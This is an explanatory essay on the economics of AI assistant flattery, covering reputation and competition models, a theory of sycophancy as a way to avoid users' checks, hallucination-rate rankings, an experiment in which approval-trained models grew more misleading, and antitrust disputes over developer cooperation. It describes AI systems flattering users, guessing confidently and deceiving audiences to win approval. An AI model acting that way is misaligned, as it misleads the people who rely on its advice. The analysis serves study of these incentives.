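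The condition describes a single deception, but flattery usually continues from month to month. The same inequality applies if *G* is the gain per month and *d* is the chance that the user notices in a given month. The monthly gain would be much smaller than $30. If it were $1 per user, a $4 margin would sustain honesty even if only one user in 400 noticed and left each month.

Conlon and Schwardmann found a 1.5-point drop in demand for a more flattering chatbot, which gives a very rough idea of how many users might leave. If 1.5% of users left each month because of flattery, a developer with a $4 margin would lose money by flattering them unless it earned more than $6 a month from each user. That would discourage flattery fairly strongly. But the estimate is imprecise, and many of the tasks had a correct answer. On questions that users can't check, far fewer would leave, and some would stay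 because of the flattery.

Rasmusen and Perri add that a high price reassures customers only if they know the firm's costs. A subscriber who pays $20 a month can't tell whether the developer earns $10 on the subscription or loses money on it, and so can't tell how much the developer would lose if subscribers left.

### What theorists conclude about rivals

Rivals reduce an honest firm's profit, which weakens its reason to stay honest, but they also give customers an alternative if it cheats. Three theorists weigh these effects differently because they assume different things about prices and about what happens to a firm that cheats.

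Hörner's case for competition starts with a monopolist whose customers see only results, which depend partly on luck. After years of good results, customers believe the firm is competent, so they blame a bad result on luck and keep paying as much as before. The firm then has no reason to keep trying, a problem Hörner takes from the economist Bengt Holmström. When the firm has rivals, customers compare it with the alternatives and can switch freely. In the equilibria Hörner studies, they leave after one bad result. This threat keeps firms working hard, but it also drives out good firms that are unlucky. If a diligent firm gets a good result 95% of the time, 54% of diligent firms would still have customers after 12 rounds.

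In Hörner's model, firms keep their incentive to maintain quality under price competition because customers take a price cut as a sign that the firm is about to stop trying. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, rejects that interpretation and concludes that price competition can destroy the incentive. Firms maintain quality because of the prices they will charge later, and a temporary price cut doesn't change those. Customers can therefore trust a discount, and a firm can use one to win customers permanently.

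Suppose a good product costs $10 to make and $12 is the lowest price at which honesty pays. In a market of 100 customers, a firm with 20 of them cuts its price to $11 for one month and permanently gains five more. It earns $25 that month instead of $40, then $50 instead of $40 in every later month, so any reasonably patient firm would gain from the cut. Its rivals have the same incentive, so the $12 price cannot last, and Kranton finds no equilibrium in which firms keep quality high.

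This result holds only if a price cut wins enough lasting customers without making the firm's market share more erratic, and if firms do not punish one another for cutting prices. Kranton suggests that guilds and professional associations helped maintain quality partly by limiting competition. German butchers' guilds, for instance, banned members from adding flour to lard, and guilds also restricted entry and output. Kranton's modern evidence includes a study by Kwoka (1984) in which advertising lowered both the price and the quality of optometrists' services. Associations also had a selfish reason to limit competition. American physicians' real incomes more than doubled in the early twentieth century after their association restricted entry.

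Bar-Isaac's *Imperfect competition and commitment* (2004, final version 2005) shows that competition can both strengthen and weaken the incentive to be honest in the same market. Kranton assumes that a firm earns nothing after it cheats, but in Bar-Isaac's model the firm can go on selling a product that everyone knows is worse. A monopolist would still keep most of its profit, so it has little to lose by cheating. If it has a few rivals, it loses more because they take its customers. With many rivals, however, honesty earns so little profit that the quick gain from cheating becomes more attractive.

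In one of Bar-Isaac's examples, the firm stays honest when it has between 3 and 23 rivals. The table applies the formulas to that example and gives both amounts as percentages of one period's honest profit.

| Number of rivals | Value of future profit lost by cheating | One-time gain from cheating | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 4.1% | No |
| 3 | 7.30% | 7.27% | Yes, barely |
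| 10 | 15.5% | 14.8% | Yes |
| 100 | 89% | 134% | No |

The margins are tiny because Bar-Isaac chose the numbers to show that such a pattern is possible. They can't be used to estimate how many AI developers would be ideal. In another example, as the firms' products become easier to substitute for one another, honesty ends, returns, and then ends again.

Bar-Isaac's assumption about what happens after a firm cheats fits assistants better than Kranton's, since OpenAI still had by far the most users after the GPT-4o episode. A developer that keeps most of its users after a scandal has less reason to fear one, and it would lose more if its rivals were stronger. Kranton's concern is also realistic, because developers offer a lot of free use to win market share, and low margins leave them with less to lose.

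All three models, however, describe experience goods, whose quality customers learn soon after use, even if Hörner's customers can't tell effort from luck. The models apply fairly well to code that runs or fails. For a medical question or a business plan, the number of rivals may matter more through its effect on whether anyone discovers the truth.

### Agreeing with people to look competent

When users can't check an answer, they may judge the source by how plausible the answer sounds. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) showed that this can lead news outlets to slant their reports toward what their audience already believes. Outlets want to seem accurate, and a report that contradicts the audience's beliefs looks like a mistake. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains that such bias can arise even if the audience doesn't want to hear its beliefs confirmed.

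The same reasoning applies to an assistant. Say a user is 70% sure that a mole is harmless. From the user's point of view, a perfect assistant has a 70% chance of calling it harmless. A weaker assistant, which is right 80% of the time whether a mole is harmless or dangerous, has only a 62% chance of doing so if it reports honestly. The answer "harmless" is therefore slight evidence that the assistant is perfect. If the user starts with even odds that it is, the probability rises to 53% after "harmless" and falls to 44% after "dangerous".

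The weaker source can thus improve its reputation by answering "harmless" even when, as in this example, its own evidence makes danger 63% likely. If the user later sees a dermatologist, the incentive reverses, because the reassurance would be wrong 63% of the time and an error would show that the source isn't perfect.

Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less bias when people receive independent evidence of the truth. They also predict more bias in stories whose outcomes take a long time to become known, according to Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006). By this reasoning, a company would have more reason to let its assistant flatter users about a business plan than about a computer program, which they can test sooner.

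Competition can also reduce bias in their model, provided the competing outlets have separate owners, because an outlet that distorts a story risks being contradicted by another. A merger would weaken this check. But assistants may be poor checks on one another even without a merger. Every AI model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favored the user's side, so someone who asks a second assistant the same leading question will probably get an answer that leans the same way, and may take the agreement as confirmation. One rival that leans less may be a better check than several that share the usual bias.

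### Flattery as a way to avoid checks

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, argue that the way people check answers can encourage flattery. (This Cheng is an economist at Florida State University, not the researcher who led the experiments on quarrels.) In their model, a user who already expects a certain figure asks an assistant for an estimate. The company has advertised the assistant's accuracy, perhaps on mathematics, but the user doesn't know whether it is as accurate on the subject they are asking about. The company chooses a policy for when the assistant is less accurate on that subject.

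The policy sets in advance how the assistant turns its best estimate into an answer. The company wants the user to keep believing its advertisement, because a user who becomes convinced that the assistant is worse than advertised will leave. The user knows the policy and may check an answer, and checking reveals the truth. The company gains nothing directly when the assistant agrees with the user. An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's expectation than the assistant's estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away.

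If users never checked, the company would exaggerate, because answers far from what users expected would look accurate. A source with strong evidence often gives such answers, while an honest source with weak evidence stays close to what users expected because it has little else to go on. This conclusion is the reverse of Gentzkow and Shapiro's because their sources choose between two answers, such as harmless or dangerous, while Cheng and Reshidi's sources give a number.

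Cheng and Reshidi's first theorem is that the company still exaggerates if users check every answer equally often. More frequent checks reduce the exaggeration but never end it. For example, a user might expect a repair to cost $10,000 when the assistant's best estimate is $12,000. With the paper's illustrative accuracy levels, the assistant would answer about $13,600 if users never checked, $12,380 if they checked a quarter of answers and $12,120 if they checked every answer.

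Users may instead accept answers they expect and look more closely at answers that surprise them. The second theorem shows that if they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the company's best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers. The third shows that for any given range of answers in which users check more often as surprise increases, a high enough advertised accuracy makes the best policy sycophantic throughout that range. No pattern of checking makes complete honesty the best policy.

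The repair estimate shows how a small amount of flattery can benefit the company. Suppose the user expects $10,000 and has a 10% chance of checking an answer that matches. That chance rises by 10 percentage points for every $1,000 between the answer and the expected amount. The assistant's own estimate is $12,000, and it is typically off by $1,000. If the advertised accuracy is nearly perfect, the company does best by minimizing the chance of a check multiplied by the average squared error a check would reveal. The errors below are measured in thousands of dollars and then squared.

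| Answer | Chance of a check | Average squared error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 (honest) | 30% | 1.00 | 0.300 |
| $11,800 | 28% | 1.04 | 0.291 |
| $11,500 | 25% | 1.25 | 0.313 |
| $10,000 (full agreement) | 10% | 5.00 | 0.500 |

Moving the answer $200 toward the user's expectation avoids some checks and adds little to the error. Moving it all the way would be a mistake because an occasional check would reveal a large error. In Cheng and Reshidi's own numerical example, the assistant moves about 85% of its estimates toward the user's expectation and exaggerates the rest.

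In the theory, sycophancy fades as the assistant's accuracy on a subject approaches the advertised level, so better models may be less sycophantic. But sycophancy spreads if the company advertises more accuracy than before and the assistant doesn't improve on that subject. A company that advertises better mathematics results could therefore have more reason to flatter users who ask about taxes, if its assistant hasn't improved on taxes.

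Cheng and Reshidi take users' checking habits as given, which is the weakest part of their argument. In their model, a user who cares only about an accurate estimate has less reason to check a surprising answer, because surprising answers are more likely to come from an accurate source. Checking them makes sense if they carry higher stakes, for example when an employer blames a worker only for mistakes that depart from normal practice. The argument also requires users to know the company's reporting policy, and few people know anything like that about their assistant.

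The model's equations do not include the number of rivals; competition is only the reason the company wants to look reliable. If users had no alternative, that motive would weaken, and so would the temptation to shade or exaggerate answers. Rivals also make checking easier, but the effect depends on how people use them. Consulting a second assistant only after a surprising answer strengthens the incentive to flatter, while checking a random sample of answers would push the company toward exaggeration instead, though only slightly if the checks were frequent. Fewer rivals could therefore make assistants more or less sycophantic in this model.

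### Whether published tests can replace users' checks

A testing firm can check thousands of answers and publish the results, so that users don't have to check for themselves. In terms of the reputation condition, this raises the chance of detection for everyone at once. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* does this for one part of candor, the willingness to admit ignorance. The test asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. The firm calls this share, in effect a rate of guessing, the hallucination rate.

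The leading developers' models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Few users could have discovered these differences alone, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell a confident guess from knowledge.

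The firm also publishes a net score, which rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones. Combined with the guessing rates, these scores imply that out of 1,000 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon would answer about 590 correctly and 45 wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5 would answer about 650 correctly and 175 wrongly, which is about 60 more correct answers and 130 more wrong ones. That trade-off could be good for a trivia quiz but very bad for questions about drug doses.

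A low guessing rate does not by itself make a model useful. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few. Conversely, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for the share of questions it answered correctly, so a buyer who looked only at that ranking would have missed how often it guessed.

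Developers can evidently change how often their models guess. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports that Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the first version of the test, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google's rate has since fallen steeply, while Anthropic's has hardly changed. The testing firm has changed the questions since then, and Google may have had other reasons to improve, so the fall only suggests that publishing the rates made a difference.

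Tests can also do harm. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it introduced this test that most evaluations had encouraged guessing, because they rewarded correct answers without penalizing wrong ones. A developer that wanted a high score therefore had reason to train its model to attempt every question. There is little sign here of another risk, that developers train on the test itself. Across 86 models, scores on the published questions and on a secret set were almost identical, with an average difference of 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

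Good test results don't guarantee satisfied users. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the firm's overall index of ability, yet Mowshowitz (2026) found that most user feedback on it was negative in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz thought the model was very good at producing answers an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

A test of factual knowledge also doesn't measure whether an assistant flatters users who already have an opinion. An assistant could readily admit that it doesn't know a date and still praise every business plan. Researchers can test for flattery even when nobody knows the right answer, by asking the same question with different hints about what the user thinks. Cheng and Reshidi cite work by Sharma and colleagues (2024), who did this with five assistants and found that the answers moved toward the user's stated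 view. A published ranking based on this method would give users information they can't easily get from their own conversations, where they see only the answer to the question as they asked it.

Such a ranking would affect profits only if people acted on it. Employers that compare products before buying might well do so, and they could write a maximum guessing rate into a contract. Casual users are less likely to read the ranking. The tester also needs to be independent of the companies it ranks, which rating agencies have not always been. If consolidation left only one good assistant, users could learn from a poor score what was wrong with it, but they would have no better assistant to choose.

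## Whether more rivals make assistants more honest

Fear for its reputation keeps a developer honest only if users would find out if it misled them. Rivals may also protect users when each developer wants to push them in a different direction, because one developer may gain by telling users what the others are hiding. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that under certain conditions users then do nearly as well as they would with an assistant whose developer wants exactly what they want.

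### How opposing biases cancel

In the paper's model, a user has to choose an action, and AI companies know things that would help. Each company also has its own preferences about what the user does. The companies first commit to how their AI models will converse, much as a developer trains a model and then releases it. In the version that most resembles the market for assistants, the user then tries the AI models, works out which one would lead to the best decisions on average, and uses only that one. Each company cares about what the user finally does, even if the user has chosen a competitor's AI model.

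The paper's main example is a doctor who consults AI models that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. Suppose there are three drugs, and each company values a prescription for its own drug as much as 30 points of patient health. The table gives invented figures for a patient who would do best on drug B.

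| Value of prescribing | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the doctor (patient's health) | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| To company A | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| To company B | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| To company C | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Average of the three companies | 70 | 80 | 60 |

Companies A and C would both like to steer the doctor away from drug B. But each drug has one company that favors it, so the biases cancel in the average of the companies' values. That average is exactly 10 points above the doctor's own value for every drug, so it ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

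This average protects the doctor even if nobody calculates it. Suppose all three companies offered misleading models. Any of them could offer an honest one instead, and the doctor would switch to it. If no company wanted to do so, each would like the misleading outcome at least as much as the honest one, and the misleading outcome would rank at least as high on the average. But outcomes rank the same on the average as they do for the doctor, who prefers the honest one. At least one company would therefore gain by being honest, so the misleading outcome can't last.

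The general condition allows unequal weights and some error. If *u* is the value of an outcome to the user and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are its values to the *k* providers, there must be weights *w* that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

*|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε*

for every action and every state of the world. The user then does at most 2*ε* worse, on average, than with a perfectly aligned model. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider could gain by changing its own model alone.

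### Merging two of the drug companies

The biases can still cancel after a merger. If company A buys company B and values both drugs equally, its model is biased toward both, while company C's model is biased toward C's drug. Weighting the two companies equally then adds the same 15 points to every drug.

The biases stop cancelling if the merged company earns more from one of its drugs than from the other. Suppose a prescription is worth 30 points to the makers of drugs A and C but only 10 to the maker of drug B. While the three companies are separate, giving the maker of drug B a larger weight makes up for its weaker bias. After the makers of A and B merge, any weight given to the merged company adds three times as much to drug A as to drug B.

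| Market | Weights | Points added to A, B and C | Most the doctor could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate companies | 20%, 60%, 20% | 6, 6, 6 | 0 |
| A and B merge | 50%, 50% | 15, 5, 15 | 10 |
| All three merge | 100% | 30, 10, 30 | 20 |

The last column gives the maximum loss the theorem allows, so the actual loss may be smaller. After the first merger, company C gains nothing when a patient who needs drug B gets drug A, and it could win the doctor over by recommending B. Once a single company owns all three drugs, no competitor can do this. For the patient in the first table, that company would value drug A at 90 points and drug B at 80, so it would prefer that the doctor prescribe A, the worse drug for that patient.

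Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small invented markets and one based on film ratings, with up to five or six providers. The user generally did better with more providers, and in most cases adding a second already made a significant difference. If real markets behaved the same way, going from two developers to one would do more harm than going from six to five. The markets had only a handful of possible states and actions, so they illustrate the theorem but can't show how many AI developers would be enough.

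### What users must be able to judge

The theory assumes that users know how good each model's advice is. An employer that tests several assistants on its own work before signing a contract comes fairly close to knowing this, but someone who asks about a business plan usually does not. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the theory makes demanding assumptions about both users, who must draw correct conclusions from what the models tell them, and providers, who must find the equilibrium of a very complicated game.

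The providers' biases also have to differ enough for some mixture of them to match the user's interests. To test this, the researchers gave an AI model 100 differently worded instructions to rate films as an average viewer would, and compared its ratings with those of real viewers. The best weighted mixture of the 100 sets of ratings had a squared error about 71% lower than the best single set. A simple average did worse than the best single set, so variety helps only with the right weights. When the researchers did not require the weights to add up to 1, the best mixture used about 26 of the 100 sets. A market with three or four leading developers offers much less variety, although their models may differ more from each other than one model does under reworded instructions.

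Even a large number of providers wouldn't help if they were all biased in the same direction, because every weighted average would share that bias. The drug example has this problem once the doctor can choose to prescribe nothing, since all three companies profit from prescriptions even though they disagree about which drug the doctor should prescribe. If each company values its own drug at 30 points, the average adds 10 points to every drug and none to prescribing nothing.

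Flattery may be a shared bias of this kind, although this is an inference, not a result of the paper. Suppose a user is considering a plan that would leave them 5 points worse off, and each of three developers gains 20 points if the user goes ahead, perhaps because an encouraged user will need more help. Even after subtracting the user's loss, each developer comes out 15 points ahead, so none wants to warn the user. Adding a fourth developer with the same interests would change nothing. But if one of the developers gained only 2 points, it would prefer that the user drop the plan, and it could attract the user by saying so.

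A developer whose assistant was too discouraging could also restore the balance. If its bias against the plan were 10 points and another developer's bias in favor were 20, giving the first twice as much weight as the second would cancel the biases, even though neither assistant was candid. A merger that removed the only dissenting developer could therefore do more damage than a merger of two large developers with the same bias. There may be few dissenting developers now, since all 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison favored the user's side. But that comparison measured how models answer, while the condition is about what developers want.

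The inference also depends on who profits from the flattery. In the theory, a provider benefits from the user's decision no matter whose model the user consulted, but AI developers earn subscription and advertising revenue only from their own users. A developer with few users has little to lose by being candid and could gain many if people noticed that its advice was better. Even if every developer gains by flattering its own users, developers can still compete to be candid, but only for users who can recognize good advice.

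### Many users and personalized models

Real developers serve many people whose interests conflict. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users and compares two kinds of market. In one, each provider can converse differently with each user, as assistants do when they draw on earlier conversations. In the other, every user gets the same model, as with open-weight models or anonymous use through an API.

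If providers personalize their models to each user and a condition similar to the earlier one holds, every user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned provider that knows only what all the providers know. If everyone gets the same model, that condition is no longer enough, and users learn nothing useful in some equilibria.

To see why, suppose one fact would help both Ann and Ben. The first provider gains 1 point if Ann learns it and loses 2 if Ben does. The second loses 2 points if Ann learns it and gains 1 if Ben does. If each provider has one model for everyone, it would lose a point overall by revealing the fact, so neither reveals it. With personalized models, the first provider tells Ann and the second tells Ben.

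Personalization also makes the result more stable. Existing users keep their guarantee when a new user with different interests arrives, whereas they can lose it in a market where everyone gets the same model. Collina and colleagues tested the condition on opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Weighted mixtures of the models' answers matched the groups' answers fairly well, and the match improved with more models, although some groups were harder to match.

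These results favor assistants that remember their users, but they depend on the assumption that users choose a model for the quality of the decisions it leads to. If Ann chooses partly because she enjoys the conversation, her provider can use the same memory to learn what she likes to hear and flatter her more precisely. A competitor with less information about her may find that flattery hard to match.

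### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, Stanford researchers El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when a model learns from approval alone. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

For each item, a model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each chose their preferred message. El and Zou then trained the first model on the messages that won a majority. In a variant that usually worked slightly better, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. GPT-4o checked the messages for misleading claims. The table gives the variant's results. A win rate of 50% would mean the training had not made a model more persuasive.

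| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
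| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. In one post, a trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Campaign statements also became more populist, for example by accusing the "radical progressive left" of an assault on the Constitution.

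The paper's abstract makes the effects look larger by giving relative increases. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which in the table is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the run with that gain. The 14.0% rise amounts to about 27 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 23, which is hard to distinguish from noise because three checks of the untrained model found rates of misleading pitches between 1.8% and 2.5%.

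The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric again increased, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation did not increase on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior on social media fell by about 6%. The evidence that approval training makes models deceptive is therefore fairly good for some kinds of message and weak for others.

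The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people in the one case the researchers tested. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, people preferred the trained Llama model's version 56% of the time. They compared only the two descriptions, so they could not penalize a false one. El and Zou note that real users might use what they already know to do so.

The experiment never varied the number of competing firms, so it is weaker evidence about rivalry than its title suggests. During training, a model's drafts competed against each other. A monopolist that trained its assistant on users' ratings would put it under the same pressure, and OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 came partly from such ratings. Consolidation would reduce this pressure only if a developer with fewer rivals cared less about approval.

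Competing for an audience's approval also differs from competing to be someone's assistant. A salesperson works for the seller, and a false claim harms the customer. The simulated customers never received the products and never dealt with the seller again. A person who relies on an assistant to choose a watch case will soon find out what the case is made of, and can stop using the assistant if it was wrong. This difference mostly disappears when users can't check the advice.

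Some customers want an assistant because it can persuade other people. A shop might compare several developers' models and choose the one that sells the most. That model could be entirely honest with the shop's managers about stock and costs while misleading the shop's customers. More competition among developers would then serve the shop better but could make its customers worse off.

### Dividing up people who want agreement

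Audiences often disagree about what they want to hear, a situation Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer analyzed in *The Market for News* (2005). They assume that readers enjoy news that confirms their beliefs, while in Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory readers want accuracy and outlets slant the news to look accurate. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers slant their reports toward beliefs that all readers share, and competition lowers the price without making the reports more accurate.

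When readers disagree, rival newspapers slant their news toward different groups. Suppose readers' preferred slants are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and their dislike of a report grows with the square of its distance from their preferred slant. A monopolist that wants to sell to everyone does best with a slant of 0. Two newspapers that choose their slants first and their prices afterward would settle at −1.5 and 1.5, which is more extreme than any reader wants. The distance between them weakens price competition, so both can charge more. A typical reader gets more slanted news than under the monopoly, but someone who reads both newspapers can piece together a balanced account.

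Assistants differ from newspapers because one assistant can give every user a different answer. It can tell a landlord that the tenant is being unreasonable and, an hour later, tell the tenant that the landlord is. The developer therefore doesn't have to choose a side or leave the other side to a rival. If most users want to hear that they are right, assistants seem closer to a news market in which readers share the same beliefs. More rivals would then lower prices without reducing flattery. Consulting a second assistant would also help less than reading a second newspaper, since both assistants would tend to favor the user asking. These are inferences from a theory about news, and they fail if enough users would pay for candor.

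Dividing users among providers can benefit users who want accuracy. In *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025), each user chooses a provider whose prediction is correct for them, and users split evenly between two providers if both are correct. A provider's market share is therefore the average of the percentage of users for whom it is correct and the percentage for whom only it is correct.

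Suppose two providers are right for the same 80% of users and split them evenly, so each has a 40% share and 20% of users have no good option. One provider then switches to a model that is right for only 75% of users, including 15% whom the other gets wrong. It gets all of that 15% and half of the 60% for whom both are right, so its share rises to 45%. Its competitor's share rises to 50%. The provider gained share by switching to a model that is less accurate overall, and users as a group also gained, because only 5% now lack an accurate provider.

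Einav and Rosenfeld found in experiments that a few firms were usually enough to reach the highest possible share of well-served users. But the users in those experiments always knew which predictions were correct. If people instead chose the provider that agreed with them, the same specialization would give them more answers they already believed.

### Agreements to stop a race toward flattery

If competition pushes developers toward flattery, they might all prefer to stop but fear losing users by stopping alone. An agreement to stop would solve the problem, and it would be easier to maintain with fewer developers. Suppose a developer that broke the agreement could win 10% of every competitor's users. In a market of two equal developers, its share would rise from 50% to 55%, a gain of one tenth, while in a market of ten it would rise from 10% to 19%, nearly doubling. A small group also has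 fewer assistants to check for violations.

The same small group of developers could agree to spend less on making their assistants honest. They might present a joint limit on expensive testing as a common standard, and most users couldn't tell whether it had made the assistants more honest. This is one reason to distrust agreements among competitors, even those with an appealing purpose.

US antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and it leaves little room for the argument that competition itself does harm. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defense.

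AI developers now face a similar dispute over the speed of their work. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate to slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they argue that a subscription is worth less if the companies agree to make slower progress than they would under competition.

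The companies' leaders had disagreed about the legal risk. Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Fortune reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December.

The suit concerns the pace of development, but its reasoning could extend to flattery. A subscriber who enjoyed an agreeable assistant could argue that the developers had agreed to withhold a feature that competition would have supplied. The developers could answer that candor improves the product, which is easier to argue than that slower development improves it. A court would still have to decide whether users were better off without a feature that some of them had chosen. Public statements of support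 fall well short of a signed contract, so the plaintiffs first have to show that an agreement exists.

Companies have sought protection from such claims. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the exemption would shield the leading companies from competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions.

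Others are more sympathetic to cooperation, at least on narrower subjects. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add the exemption to the annual defense bill. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on security risks. The case for such a law is less obvious for flattery, which mostly affects the user and those around them, whereas security flaws can harm people who never use the product.

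Developers may not need an antitrust exemption for every useful kind of cooperation. The lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law gives them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) weighed whether safety cooperation among competitors fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Developing a shared test for flattery would probably carry less legal risk than agreeing on how much flattery to allow, because each developer could still decide what to do about its score.

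Two developers that agreed to limit flattery in their assistants might face an antitrust suit. If they merged, the combined company could adopt the same limit without needing an agreement. It could also drop the limit with no partner to object, and there would be one fewer competitor to offer users something better.

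## What competition did to credit ratings, vehicle inspections and local news

Rating agencies, vehicle inspection stations and newspapers all sell judgments that may be unwelcome to someone. Economists have measured how those judgments changed when new competitors entered each market. More competition often made them worse, although the evidence is stronger for vehicle inspections than for ratings or news. How far this finding applies to AI assistants depends on who pays for a judgment and what that person wants from it.

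### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A credit rating is a grade, from AAA down to D, for how likely a borrower is to repay. The company that issues the bonds pays the agency, and investors read the ratings for free. Agencies charged investors until the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made it easy to share a rating without paying for it. Bond issuers want high ratings because they lower borrowing costs, but those ratings are worth little if investors stop trusting them.

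Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), which had long dominated the market, responded to the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in a group of transport industries that includes airlines and pipelines. This variation let Becker and Milbourn compare industries where competition increased a lot with industries where it increased little, while controlling for anything that affected all industries in the same year.

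The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−, for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time and controlled for its accounts, the effect shrank to one firm in nine. It was larger for firms with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

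The ratings also became worse at predicting default. When Fitch's share was 13%, firms with a speculative rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with an investment-grade rating, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was 31%. These ratios aren't adjusted for year or industry, so the business cycle could explain part of the drop. But when Becker and Milbourn controlled for both, and for the firms' accounts, the predictive power of ratings still fell by nearly two-thirds. The sample contained fewer than 200 defaults, and the result was only marginally significant in the most demanding test, which allowed ratings to work better in some years and industries than in others.

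Fitch's growth was not random, and it may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that its growth followed borrowing or profits. Within an industry, Fitch tended to rate the bonds to which the older agencies had given low grades, which would make the study understate the effect. However, in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. They concluded that competition does not inflate ratings. Their result directly contradicts Becker and Milbourn's finding about rating levels. It bears less directly on the finding about default prediction, though the same unobserved differences could have distorted that too.

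Incumbents also don't respond to every competitor in the same way. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined government ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after another agency, DBRS, gained share. DBRS itself seems to have been lenient to win business, so an incumbent may sometimes do better by being stricter than a lenient newcomer. The study also found that regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

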